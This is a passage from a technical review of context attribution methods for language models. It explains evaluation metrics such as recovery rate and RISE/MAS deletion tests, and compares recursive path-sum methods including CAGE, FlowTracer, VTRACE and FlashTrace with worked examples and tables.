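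The ceiling explains only part of the low scores on these tasks. With eight keys, the seven methods that Liang and colleagues compare recover between 0.5% and 14% of the evidence, and six recover less than the 10% expected from a random ranking. Other tokens, such as the keys repeated in the question, may use up the budget.

Liang and colleagues raise the budget to 20% for chains of six assignments and 30% for chains of ten. For variable tracking, they also rank only the tokens in the passage, so instructions and questions can't take up any of the budget. This restriction may be one reason for the large disagreement between papers described earlier. Budget differences can't fully explain it, because both papers use 10% on the two tasks with the shortest chains, where Liang and colleagues still report 81% and 70% for Information Flow Routes, far above Pan and colleagues' figures. Comparing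 recovery rates across papers requires checking which tokens were eligible for ranking.

**Attribution coverage.** Walker and Ewetz want a method to find all the needed sentences and divide the credit fairly evenly among them. With $n$ needed sentences, an even share is $1/n$, and a sentence counts as covered if its share of the total credit is between $0.5/n$ and $1.5/n$. Attribution coverage is the fraction of needed sentences that are covered.

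If three sentences are needed, each must get between 17% and 50% of the credit to count. If a method gives them 60%, 20% and 10%, and the remaining 10% goes to distractors, only the second sentence counts. Coverage is then one third, even though the needed sentences got 90% of the credit. The measure assumes that every needed sentence matters about equally, but the model may not have used them equally. In one table, Pan and colleagues label a value "attribution coverage", but it is identical to their recovery rate on HotpotQA, so they probably mean recovery rate there.

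Liang and colleagues use a stricter measure, full-support recall, for HotpotQA, where finding only half the evidence is often useless. They rank sentences by the sum of their positive token scores, then select from the top until the next sentence would bring the total above 30% of the passage tokens. An example scores 1 if the selection includes every official supporting fact, and 0 otherwise. A method that finds one of two supporting sentences therefore scores 0, whereas its recovery rate would be about half.

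Summing token scores tends to favour long sentences, though long sentences also use more of the budget. The released HotpotQA set has only 48 examples, so a gap of ten percentage points between two methods is a difference of about five questions.

### Masked prompts are unlike anything in training

A deletion test replaces parts of the prompt with end-of-text markers, and after ten steps they make up half the prompt. Models are trained on few prompts like that, so a fall in the response score may be due to the unfamiliar input as well as the missing evidence. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* calls this a fundamental limitation of deleting the input step by step. Masking can even add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if a tester reveals an oval patch of an image on a plain background, a classifier may classify it as a balloon.

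*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), also for images, partly defends the deletion test because it begins with the real input, so at least its early steps stay close to normal. An insertion test instead begins with a blank input and adds the top-ranked parts one by one. The defence works best when most of the drop in the model's score happens in the first few deletion steps. For a weak attribution method, much of the area under the curve comes from the later steps, where the prompt is mostly markers.

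The choice of mask can also change which attribution method ranks highest. When Walker and colleagues masked pixels with random values or an average colour instead of black, the new RISE deletion rankings correlated only weakly with the old ones (0.24 to 0.37 on the standard ImageNet photographs). MAS rankings were more consistent, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.68. This experiment would be worth repeating on language models, for instance by masking with plausible substitute words instead of end-of-text markers.

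### Redundant evidence and sparse explanations

Leave-one-out can miss redundant passages, and deletion tests also handle them poorly. If either of two passages is enough for the answer, the deletion curve goes 1, 1, 0 whichever is removed first, so both rankings get the same poor RISE score of 0.75. Dividing the credit equally is a reasonable explanation here, but it scores no better than giving all the credit to one passage.

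Deletion tests also favour explanations that mark as little as possible. Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, exploited this by building an attribution method directly from the tests. It searches for an order of image patches that scores well, then sets the size of each patch's attribution to fit MAS. Across 12 metrics it beat seven existing methods by an average of 12%. It hadn't been optimized for six of those metrics, so the gains didn't come only from fitting the tests.

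But for a photograph of an elephant, the best-scoring explanation marked mainly the tusks, because those were enough for the classifier. An explanation that marked all the relevant features scored lower. Someone checking which documents support a chatbot's answer may well want the second kind.

### The test and the method may explain different things

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, RISE and MAS scores cover the whole response. The single-pass methods they compare against explain only the answer, by scoring each answer token separately and averaging the results. The test therefore also evaluates these methods on text they weren't used to explain.

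In the earlier pens problem, for example, the prompt mentions that Anna's brother is 9. Suppose the model's reasoning includes the sentence "Her brother's age, 9, doesn't matter." Masking the "9" in the prompt makes that sentence much less probable, so the test counts "9" as important. A method that explains only the answer would be right to rank "9" near the bottom, but it would get a lower score for doing so. When the reasoning has hundreds of tokens and the answer has five, the answer may contribute very little to the total.

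A method has an advantage in the test if it explains the reasoning as well as the answer. Recursive attribution partly does this, because it also explains the reasoning tokens that influenced the answer. Liang and colleagues' method goes further by explaining the log-probability of the whole response, and it replaces masked prompt tokens with the same end-of-text marker that the test uses. This is a legitimate quantity to explain, but it is almost exactly what the test measures.

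It's unclear how much the mismatch affects the published rankings. It doesn't seem to have lowered the score of Pan and colleagues' method much on MoreHopQA. The method scored about the same there with and without recursion (see the previous section), and without recursion it explains only the answer. A cleaner comparison would give every method the same target span and score only that span.

### Keeping only correct answers

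Pan and colleagues test attributions only on responses with a correct final answer, arguing that flawed reasoning would add noise. They sample 100 of these responses per dataset, except for HotpotQA, where they use 66 because the model answered fewer questions correctly. (The files they later released contain 48 examples for HotpotQA and 95 for MoreHopQA.) The tests therefore exclude wrong answers, which people often want explained.

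They reply that only the recovery rate needs the filter. Looking for planted evidence makes little sense if the model failed to use it, while RISE and MAS measure how the response depends on the prompt, whether or not the response is right. But the filter is weaker than this reply suggests, because a model that answers correctly may have already known the answer without using the evidence.

To check that the filter hadn't produced their results, they reran HotpotQA without it, using longer prompts. FlashTrace is their own method, and lower scores are better:

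| Method | RISE, 2,048 tokens | MAS, 2,048 tokens | RISE, 4,096 tokens | MAS, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.383 | 0.544 | 0.232 | 0.291 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.059 | 0.139 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| FlashTrace | 0.036 | 0.118 | 0.025 | 0.106 |

FlashTrace stays ahead, so the filter doesn't seem to explain its lead on this task. But the rerun changed the prompt length as well, so it can't show how much the filter alone affects the scores. It also leaves out MATH, where a wrong answer usually comes from an error in the reasoning itself.

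All three methods get lower (better) scores at 4,096 tokens, and the test itself gets easier as prompts grow, so the lower scores are weak evidence for Pan and colleagues' conclusion that their method is reliable on long prompts. Each step masks 5% of the prompt, which is about 102 tokens at the shorter length and 205 at the longer one, while the supporting paragraphs stay the same size. The first step can therefore remove more of the evidence even if the ranking is no better. If the code measures the RISE area with straight lines between points, as it does for MAS, 0.025 is the lowest score that a 20-step test can give. In that case, FlashTrace already has the lowest possible score at 4,096 tokens, and the test could not detect further improvement.

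## Exact recursion over a graph of influences

Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), performs recursive attribution. It applies a base attribution method to every piece of text the model wrote, then passes the credit back along every chain of influence until all of it reaches the prompt. The calculation is exact in that it leaves out no chain, but the scores can still be wrong if the base method is wrong or if influence doesn't combine the way CAGE assumes.

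### Building the graph

CAGE divides the text into units, which can be tokens or sentences. Walker and Ewetz define the method for tokens but use sentences in their experiments to save computation. Building the graph takes three steps:

1. For every unit the model wrote, run the base method to score all the text before it, including earlier reasoning.
2. Set negative scores to zero.
3. Divide each unit's scores by their sum, so that they add up to one.

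Suppose the base method explains a reasoning sentence with raw scores of 2.4, 0.6 and −1 for three prompt sentences. After the last two steps, the scores are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Each score becomes the weight of an arrow from the source sentence to the sentence it influenced. Arrows always point forward in the text, and no arrow points into the prompt, because the model didn't write it.

CAGE requires scores for every unit the model wrote, so running the base method takes up nearly all its computation. When each unit is a single token, this is the exhaustive token-level rollout.

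Gradient and attention methods produce scores between tokens, so Walker and Ewetz average these scores to get one score between two sentences. Averaging can hide a single important token, such as a number in a 20-word sentence whose other words don't matter. Methods that remove text avoid this problem because they can remove the whole sentence and measure the effect.

### Adding up the paths

Take a text with two prompt tokens, $a$ and $b$, two reasoning tokens, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and an answer, $o$. After scaling, the direct influences are:

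| Token explained | $a$ | $b$ | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 0.80 | 0.20 | | |
| $r_2$ | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | |
| $o$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

By direct influence on the answer, $a$ and $b$ tie at 0.05, and the reasoning has the other 90% of the credit. CAGE passes that credit back, starting with the latest reasoning token:

- $r_2$ holds 0.70. It passes on 0.07 to $a$, 0.21 to $b$ and 0.42 to $r_1$.
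- $r_1$ now holds 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62. It passes on 0.496 to $a$ and 0.124 to $b$.

The total influence of $a$ is 0.05 + 0.07 + 0.496 = 0.616, and that of $b$ is 0.05 + 0.21 + 0.124 = 0.384. So $a$ matters much more than $b$, mainly because $r_1$ depends on $a$ and $r_2$ depends on $r_1$. The path from $a$ through both reasoning tokens contributes 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336. If we stopped after two hops, we would miss that path and rank $b$ first, by 0.30 to 0.28.

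In matrix form, let $A_{ij}$ be the direct influence of unit $j$ on unit $i$, with rows of zeros for the prompt. The entry $(A^2)_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik}A_{kj}$ adds up all the two-hop paths from $j$ to $i$, the matrix $A^3$ does the same for three hops, and so on. Total influence is the sum over all lengths:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

The sum is finite because every hop goes to an earlier unit and the trail ends at the prompt. If the model wrote $M$ units, no path has more than $M$ hops, so $A^{M+1} = 0$. Multiplying out then gives

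$$(I-A)(I + A + \dots + A^M) = I - A^{M+1} = I,$$

so the inverse exists and equals the sum in the second bracket. Multiplying that sum by $A$ gives $Y$.

The prompt scores for one target also sum to one. The first unit the model writes has only the prompt to draw on, so all its credit goes there. A later unit gives some credit to the prompt directly and the rest to earlier units, which in turn pass everything they receive to the prompt. No credit gets lost along the way. (The exception is a unit with no positive scores at all, which leaves nothing to scale.)

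The weights can also be read as the probabilities of each hop in a random walk backward from the answer. The walk ends at $a$ with probability 0.616 and at $b$ with probability 0.384. It passes through $r_1$ with probability 0.62 and $r_2$ with probability 0.70, so the reasoning scores overlap with the prompt scores and shouldn't be added to them.

For a target span of several units, CAGE adds up their rows of $Y$, so each unit counts equally.

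The CAGE paper's formula for a single target adds $A_{\tau,i}$ times row $i$ to the target's row $\tau$, for each earlier unit $i$. If an implementation uses the original weights throughout, it covers only paths of up to two hops, and the prompt scores in the example sum to 0.58. To include longer paths, it has to update the target's row after each addition, as in the calculation above. The matrix formula doesn't have this problem.

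### What CAGE improved

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. They used five base methods and compared CAGE with single-pass attribution for each one. On Math, their set of short word problems, they measured attribution coverage, which rewards giving each needed sentence a similar share of the credit. These are the averages over the four models:

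| Base method | Single-pass coverage | CAGE coverage | Models on which CAGE won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.419 | 0.445 | 2 of 4 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.356 | 0.388 | 3 of 4 |
| Context length probing | 0.411 | 0.472 | 4 of 4 |
| ReAGent | 0.252 | 0.451 | 4 of 4 |
| Perturbation (removing one sentence at a time) | 0.230 | 0.431 | 4 of 4 |

CAGE won 17 of the 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. The gain averaged about 87% for ReAGent and perturbation but only 6% for the two methods that use gradients. The largest gain, 134%, raised ReAGent's score from 0.196 to 0.458 on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. All three losses were for gradient methods and were small (0.160 to 0.151, 0.582 to 0.580 and 0.406 to 0.399).

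So recursion mostly raised the weakest base methods to about the level of the others. That makes some sense, because removing prompt text while keeping the reasoning fixed misses the prompt's influence through the reasoning, which recursion is meant to restore. But context length probing also keeps the reasoning fixed, and it gained only 15%. On the larger Qwen model, integrated gradients without CAGE had the best coverage.

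The coverage test is also fairly artificial. Its distractors all read "Unrelated sentence.", so they contain no names or numbers that the model could confuse with the real ones. A problem that also listed what Anna's brother bought would be much harder. And the test counts every original sentence as needed, although a word problem can contain facts that the solution doesn't use.

CAGE did better on the deletion tests, winning all 120 comparisons on RISE and MAS across three datasets, with average improvements of 11 to 16%. Some of the improvements were tiny, such as 0.185 to 0.184 on RISE for context length probing on Facts. Others were much larger, such as 0.404 to 0.256 on MAS for ReAGent on Math with the smallest model. The comparisons overlap a lot, since RISE and MAS use the same deletions, but a method that did nothing useful would be unlikely to win all of them.

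It's less clear that following the paths caused the gain, because CAGE also explains some of the reasoning. Adding up the prompt's direct influence on every reasoning sentence might achieve much of the same gain. Comparing CAGE with that simpler method would show how much the path weights add.

### Is influence transitive?

CAGE assumes that influence is transitive. If a prompt sentence influenced a reasoning sentence, and that reasoning sentence influenced the answer, then the prompt sentence gets credit for the answer. This assumption can fail when the answer uses only part of the reasoning sentence.

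Suppose a prompt contains "Alice is at the market" and "Her bag holds 7 apples." The model writes "Alice has 7 apples" and then answers "7". Say the first prompt sentence gets 40% of the credit for the reasoning sentence, the second gets 60%, and the reasoning sentence gets 90% of the credit for the answer. CAGE then gives the first prompt sentence 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of the credit for the answer, even though that sentence supplied only the name, and changing Alice to Beth would leave the answer at 7.

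The graph has a single node for "Alice has 7 apples", so it doesn't record which part of the sentence the answer used. With tokens as units, the answer's credit can go to the "7" in the reasoning and from there to the "7" in the prompt. A little credit may still reach the name, because the model wrote "7" just after "Alice has". That could be correct if the prompt also said how many apples Beth has, because the model would then need the name to pick the right number.

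Smaller units don't always separate things this neatly, because a token's vector can hold information about more than the token itself. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced attention through solutions to maths word problems and found that the tokens carrying the most information were often punctuation marks and line breaks. These tokens seem to collect information from earlier tokens and pass it on. If the answer draws on the full stop after "Alice has 7 apples", the name and the number are mixed together again, inside one token.

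Smaller units do nothing to fix another kind of failure. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) discusses a well-known example from philosophy in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who dodges and survives. The boulder caused the dodge and the dodge caused the survival, but it would be odd to conclude that the boulder caused the survival. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, also deny that causation is always transitive, and contrast their account with the philosopher David Lewis's, in which a chain of dependences is enough for causation. CAGE resembles a weighted version of Lewis's account.

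Something similar could easily happen in a model's reasoning. Suppose a prompt includes a misleading hint that the answer is B. The model writes "The hint says B, but let me check", checks, and answers A, as it would have without the hint. CAGE can still give the hint credit for the answer, because the hint led to the check, which led to A.

One of Walker and Ewetz's examples is hard to interpret for this reason. A prompt lists five claims, and the model repeats the second, third and fifth. When they use CAGE to explain the last two repeated claims, it also credits the second claim in the prompt. They take this as a sign that the model keeps track of what it has already listed, to avoid repeating itself. They may be right, but CAGE would credit the second claim whenever the earlier list item influenced the later ones in any way, such as by setting the format.

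One could measure how often this matters by writing problems like the apples one, where a reasoning sentence combines a fact the answer needs with one it doesn't. Changing the unneeded fact and rerunning the model would show whether that fact deserved any credit.

### A different kind of attribution graph

A graph needs nodes smaller than tokens to separate the name from the number inside one vector. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic built such graphs, which, confusingly, they also call attribution graphs. Their nodes include features, patterns of internal activity that often match a recognizable concept. Each graph shows how these features combine to produce one output token.

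In one example, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has separate paths to the output from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each passing through features for saying that word's first letter. CAGE could attribute the output to the three words but couldn't show how the model used them.

To get this extra detail, Ameisen and colleagues first train a replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks, which they estimate would take about 3,800 GPU-hours for a 9-billion-parameter model. Their graphs also treat the attention weights as fixed, so they have the same limitation as Information Flow Routes.

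To decide which features to keep, Ameisen and colleagues add up influence over all paths with the same matrix formula as CAGE. They also tested the graph by switching features off. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is encouraging for path sums in general, but they designed their graph so that the direct effects between features are linear, an advantage that CAGE lacks.

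Other papers use the term differently. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), the graph has a node for each token position at each layer, while *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs from features averaged over conversation turns. The name CAGE also refers to an unrelated method for generating citations (*CAGE*, 2026).

### Linearity and negative scores

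CAGE is linear because it multiplies weights along each path and adds up the results, but real reasoning is often nonlinear. When a model writes "3 times 4 is 12", for example, removing either the 3 or the 4 ruins the calculation. CAGE can only divide the credit between them, as if each had independently contributed part of the 12.

Walker and Ewetz reply that they intend CAGE as a simplified picture of how influence spreads, not as a description of the model's internal computation. They point out that integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and many other methods also use linear approximations. This shows that linear approximation is common in the field, but not that it's accurate here. CAGE also relies on it more heavily than a single-pass method does, because an error in the scores for an early sentence affects every later sentence that depends on it.

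Scaling each unit's scores to sum to one is another simplification. A sentence with raw scores of 0.01 and 0.03 gets the same weights as one with scores of 10 and 30, even if the first sentence hardly depended on the earlier text. The scaling also means that CAGE always divides all the credit among the words of the prompt, even when a model answers a question about *Hamlet* from memory.

Discarding negative scores matters most in cases like the boulder. The boulder endangers the hiker directly, but it also leads to the dodge, and the two effects roughly cancel. Setting negative scores to zero removes the direct danger and leaves only the helpful path, so the boulder looks like a cause of survival.

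Walker and Ewetz argue that negative scores would make the path sums unstable, with signs flipping back and forth and values growing out of control. They tested this on 100 MoreHopQA questions by removing the scaling, and then by also keeping the negative scores. These are the RISE scores, where lower is better:

| Model and base method | Single-pass | CAGE | CAGE without scaling | CAGE without scaling, negative scores kept |
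|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, perturbation | 0.241 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| Qwen 3 14B, perturbation | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.180 |
| Qwen 3 8B, attention × integrated gradients | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |

Scaling clearly helps when the base method is perturbation. With attention × integrated gradients, removing scaling slightly improved the score on the 8B model and left it at 0.332 on the 14B model, contrary to the paper's claim that relaxing either rule consistently makes the results worse.

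We learn less about negative scores from the experiment. Once the scaling was gone, keeping them made almost no difference. The more interesting combination would keep the signs and divide each row by the sum of its absolute values, but Walker and Ewetz didn't test it. No weight would then exceed one in size, so no path could grow out of control. Positive and negative paths could still cancel, but that's the right result in cases like the boulder.

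Some methods take absolute values instead of discarding negative scores. Ameisen and colleagues do this when they prune their graphs, and so does *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026), which maps the influence of each reasoning step on later ones. A passage that pushed the model away from its answer then counts as influential. This is useful for finding everything that mattered, but the scores no longer distinguish evidence for the answer from evidence against it.

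### FlowTracer: finding the important reasoning tokens

Dong and colleagues' FlowTracer also adds up paths, but it does so to find which reasoning tokens carry information from the prompt to the answer. Its direct influences are attention weights averaged over all the heads in the middle third of the layers, which can be computed in one forward pass.

Raw attention has many paths that never reach the answer, such as paths into an idea that the model later drops. FlowTracer therefore first works out how much of each token's influence gets there. Write $W_{ik}$ for the influence of token $i$ on a later token $k$. Answer tokens get $h = 1$, and for every other token

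$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k).$$

It then replaces each weight with

$$W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}.$$

Each token's new outgoing weights sum to one, so all the flow that enters a reasoning token leaves it and eventually reaches the answer. CAGE instead makes each unit's incoming weights sum to one.

With the weights from the five-token example, $h(a) = 0.616$ and $h(b) = 0.384$, the same scores that CAGE gives them. But FlowTracer uses these values only to adjust the weights. It then sends an equal amount of flow from every prompt token, so $a$ and $b$ each start with 0.5. About 0.56 of the flow passes through $r_1$ and 0.71 through $r_2$. The flow shows which reasoning token matters more, but it isn't a good guide to which part of the prompt mattered, because every prompt token starts with the same amount.

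Dong and colleagues checked the flow scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and let a 4-billion-parameter model write its answer again:

| Tokens blocked | Answer changed | Answer switched between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The scores pick out tokens that matter. But many high-flow tokens are punctuation marks, so blocking random punctuation would be a useful control.

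FlowTracer is mainly used in training. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, a model writes several solutions, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The usual method weights every token in a solution equally, even though some contribute much more to the answer. FlowTracer gives the 40% of tokens with the highest flow 1.5 times the normal weight. For an 8-billion-parameter model limited to about 1,000 tokens, this raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 39.4% to 43.4% and added about 2% to the training time.

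Roughly half of that gain doesn't depend on following paths, since choosing tokens by their attention scores alone reached 41.3%. Ranking tokens by flow was useful, but the sizes of the scores weren't. When Dong and colleagues weighted each token of a 4-billion-parameter model by its raw flow, accuracy fell to 28.7%, compared with 37.1% from ordinary training. Better training is also indirect evidence for an attribution method, because giving certain tokens extra weight might help for reasons unrelated to their effect on a particular answer.

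### VTRACE: adding images

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends path sums to models that reason about images. Its method, VTRACE, treats each small patch of an image as a token. A token's direct influence on a later token depends on how closely the information it sends through attention matches the total change at the later position. VTRACE first subtracts the average for all image patches or all prompt text, so that a token gets credit only for what distinguishes it from other tokens of the same kind.

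VTRACE then discards negative scores and adds up the paths as CAGE does, but scales the scores differently. It divides the whole matrix by its largest entry, so the scores for one token don't have to sum to one, and the total can grow or shrink quickly over long paths. Ten hops multiply it by about 1,000 if the scores into each token sum to 2, and divide it by about 1,000 if they sum to 0.5. To control this, VTRACE has a setting that shrinks the weight of each extra hop. Yuan and colleagues got the best results for VTRACE with no shrinking, but when they added path sums to Information Flow Routes, halving the weight at each hop worked best.

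In experiments with VTRACE, counting longer paths raised the image's share of the credit for the answer from 0.7% with direct influence alone to 1.6% with paths of up to two hops, 6.2% with up to eight, and 8.5% with all paths. In one example, the question depends on an officer's cap. The image patch with the cap ranks 164th of 176 by direct influence but second when VTRACE includes every path.

The path sum also made the rankings more faithful. On deletion tests covering both image and text, RISE was 0.273 without the path sum and 0.187 with it. This is a much larger effect than Pan and colleagues found when they added a recursive hop on multi-step text questions. Part of the difference may be that VTRACE also traces influence *between* prompt tokens, so one word of the question can get credit for information it passes to a later word. Removing the path sum removes those hops too, so the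 result doesn't show how much tracing through the written reasoning contributed.

Even with all the paths included, image and text scores may not be on the same scale. VTRACE corrects this by masking the image, then the text, then both, and measuring how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. Call these drops $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$. The image's contribution is its Shapley value,

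$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T),$$

and the formula for the text is the same with $I$ and $T$ swapped. Suppose the three drops are 6, 2 and 10. The image's contribution is then 7 and the text's is 3, so VTRACE multiplies all the image scores by whatever number gives the image 70% of the total. The order of the image patches among themselves stays the same. This step had a smaller effect than the path sum, improving RISE from 0.200 to 0.187.

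VTRACE beat seven other methods on six sets of visual reasoning problems, and its deletion scores averaged 18% lower than the best of theirs when the test covered both image and text. It also did best on questions that the model got wrong, which most of the text experiments leave out. But VTRACE can miss an important part of the image if the written reasoning doesn't clearly reflect it.

After VTRACE has built its matrix, it can explain any part of the response with little extra computation. Explaining one target span took 0.24 seconds, and explaining every generated token took 0.26. Memory is more of a constraint. VTRACE used 31 GB for a text of about 3,000 tokens. It stores an attention weight for every pair of tokens in every head and layer, so a text ten times as long would need about a hundred times as much memory for those weights.

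## The span-wise approximation to recursive attribution

CAGE has to run its base method once for every unit the model wrote. FlashTrace (Pan et al., ICML 2026) instead adds up the hidden vectors of many tokens and explains the sum in one pass. The first pass explains the answer. The next explains all the reasoning tokens together, giving more weight to those that got more credit for the answer. FlashTrace takes far less computation, but summing loses information about individual tokens, and stopping after a few passes leaves some credit untraced.

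### Scoring one term of a sum

FlashTrace takes its scoring rule from ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà developed for small text classifiers (*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, 2022). An attention block's output is a sum of vectors, and earlier work measured each vector's contribution by its length. Ferrando and colleagues saw two problems with using length. The outputs at different positions all point in roughly the same direction, but the vectors summed to produce them are more scattered, so a long vector can point away from the total. A few coordinates also have very large values, which dominate any measure that squares the coordinates.

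They therefore measure how close a term $z$ is to the total $y$, using the L1 norm $\|\cdot\|_1$, which adds up the absolute values of the coordinates:

$$\text{prox}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|y - z\|_1\big).$$

This is the amount by which $y$ shrinks when we take $z$ away, or zero if $y$ doesn't shrink. Suppose $y = (5, 2)$ is the sum of three terms:

| Term $z$ | $y - z$ | Score | Share of credit |
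|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | (1, 1) | 7 − 2 = 5 | 71% |
| (3, −1) | (2, 3) | 7 − 5 = 2 | 29% |
| (−2, 2) | (7, 0) | 7 − 7 = 0 | 0% |

The last term has the same sign as the total in one coordinate and the opposite sign in the other, so the two effects cancel and the term gets no credit.

To test the rule, Ferrando and colleagues removed the highest-scored words from a text and measured how far the probability of the model's prediction fell. With BERT, a small language model, on short film reviews, the average drop was 0.134 when they scored terms by length, 0.300 with straight-line distance, and 0.317 with L1 distance. Most of the gain therefore came from switching from length to distance. The choice of L1 mattered more for some other models, but on a grammar task with BERT it made almost no difference (0.372 against 0.374).

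ALTI and Information Flow Routes use these scores differently. ALTI puts the scores for each layer into a matrix $C^l$, whose rows sum to one, and multiplies the matrices together:

$$R = C^L\, C^{L-1} \cdots C^1.$$

Multiplying the scores across all $L$ layers traces the mixing of information back to the input words. Ferrando and Voita use the same score without the multiplication. They trace down from the top of the model, score each earlier position separately in each attention head, and discard connections that score below a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.04. Both methods explain one position at a time, so a long target span takes many separate calculations.

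### Explaining a whole span in one pass

FlashTrace starts with an ordinary forward pass over the prompt, reasoning and answer, and records the vectors in every layer. Let $S$ be the target span and $w_i$ the weight of each token in it. In the first pass the span is the answer and every weight is 1. For each layer, FlashTrace adds up the vectors that the span's positions hold just after the attention block:

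$$Y = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, x_i^{\text{mid}}.$$

It then needs the total that each source $j$ contributed to this sum. In any one attention head, source $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ to position $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is the source's transformed vector. Since $v_j$ is the same for every target, it comes out of the sum:

$$Z_j = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, \alpha_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, \alpha_{ij}.$$

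Suppose the answer to Anna's problem is "17 pens", and in one attention head "17" attends to the prompt's "5" with weight 0.1 and "pens" attends to it with weight 0.3. The contribution of "5" to the span is then $(0.1 + 0.3)\,v_j = 0.4\,v_j$. For a span of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace adds up 5,000 attention weights for each source, scales one vector by the sum, and calculates one score, $\text{prox}(Z_j, Y)$. A token-by-token method would calculate 5,000 scores.

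Before each attention block, the model normalises every vector by its overall size. This step isn't linear, so the contributions aren't strictly additive. FlashTrace avoids this problem by fixing the scaling factors at their forward-pass values, as ALTI and Information Flow Routes do. Pan and colleagues argue that this adds no new error, and that errors don't build up with depth because each layer uses its own recorded factors. They also point out that FlashTrace's results are close to those of the exhaustive token-level rollout. But they built the rollout on Information Flow Routes, which fixes the factors in the same way, so this comparison can't detect an error from fixing them.

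**The residual and feed-forward terms.** The residual stream and the feed-forward block also feed the span's vectors, and FlashTrace scores each of them for the span as a whole:

$$e_{\text{res}} = \text{prox}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} w_i x_i^{\text{in}},\; Y\Big), \qquad e_{\text{ffn}} = \text{prox}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} w_i\, \text{FFN}_i,\; \sum_{i \in S} w_i x_i^{\text{out}}\Big).$$

Here $x_i^{\text{in}}$ and $x_i^{\text{out}}$ are the vectors entering and leaving the layer. Within each layer, FlashTrace divides the score of each source token by the sum of all the token scores and $e_{\text{res}}$. It then adds the results over all heads and layers, and rescales the totals to sum to one. (The pseudocode also uses $e_{\text{ffn}}$ at this step but gives no formula for it.)

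The residual score controls how much each layer counts, and isn't assigned to any token. Suppose that in a lower layer a prompt token scores 1, a reasoning token scores 3 and the residual scores 16. Dividing by their sum gives the tokens 0.05 and 0.15. In a higher layer the scores are 4, 1 and 5, so the tokens get 0.40 and 0.10. Across both layers, the prompt token totals 0.45 and the reasoning token 0.25, or 64% and 36% after rescaling. The higher layer has more influence on the result because attention changed the span's vectors more there.

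### Passing the credit back

The first pass gives scores $w^{(0)}$ over the prompt and the reasoning. FlashTrace keeps the prompt scores and uses the reasoning scores to weight the tokens in the next target, so a reasoning token with 20% of the credit counts four times as much as one with 5%. The factoring still works because these scores are scalars that multiply the attention weights.

Multiplying every weight in a span by the same number has no effect on the result. Both $Y$ and $Z_j$ grow in proportion, so the proximity scores do too, and the rescaling removes the difference. The second pass therefore can't tell whether the reasoning had 90% of the credit or 10%. To put this back, FlashTrace records the share of credit that went to the reasoning in each pass,

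$$\rho_k = \sum_{t \in \text{reasoning}} w_t^{(k)},$$

and discounts the later prompt scores accordingly. With $K$ recursive hops, the final score of prompt token $j$ is

$$w_j^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w_j^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, w_j^{(2)} + \dots + \rho_0 \cdots \rho_{K-1}\, w_j^{(K)}.$$

Apart from the summing, this differs from CAGE's calculation in two ways. When an answer has several tokens, the later ones draw on the earlier ones, and FlashTrace drops the credit that goes to answer tokens. The pseudocode also doesn't exclude a position's attention to itself, so some credit can stay on the same reasoning token from one hop to the next, whereas in CAGE every hop moves credit to earlier text.

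Pan and colleagues set $K = 1$ in all their main experiments, so FlashTrace usually makes two passes, one for the answer and one for the reasoning. The released FlashTrace package works on Llama, Qwen2 and Qwen3 models. Users can choose another value of $K$, and they must mark where the reasoning and the answer begin and end.

### The cost of a pass

Let $N$ be the length of the whole text, $M$ the length of the target span and $D$ the length of a hidden vector. A token-by-token method compares two vectors of length $D$ for every pair of target and source, which takes about $M \cdot N \cdot D$ operations per layer. FlashTrace needs $M \cdot N$ operations to add up the attention weights and $N \cdot D$ to scale and score one vector per source. The total for each layer and hop is

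$$M N + N D = N(M + D).$$

Here are the counts for a 2,000-token prompt and $D = 4{,}096$, the size that Pan and colleagues give as typical:

| Span length $M$ | Token by token, $MND$ | Adding attention weights, $MN$ | Scoring vectors, $ND$ | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 860 million | 0.2 million | 8.6 million | 98 times |
| 5,000 | 143 billion | 35 million | 29 million | 2,250 times |
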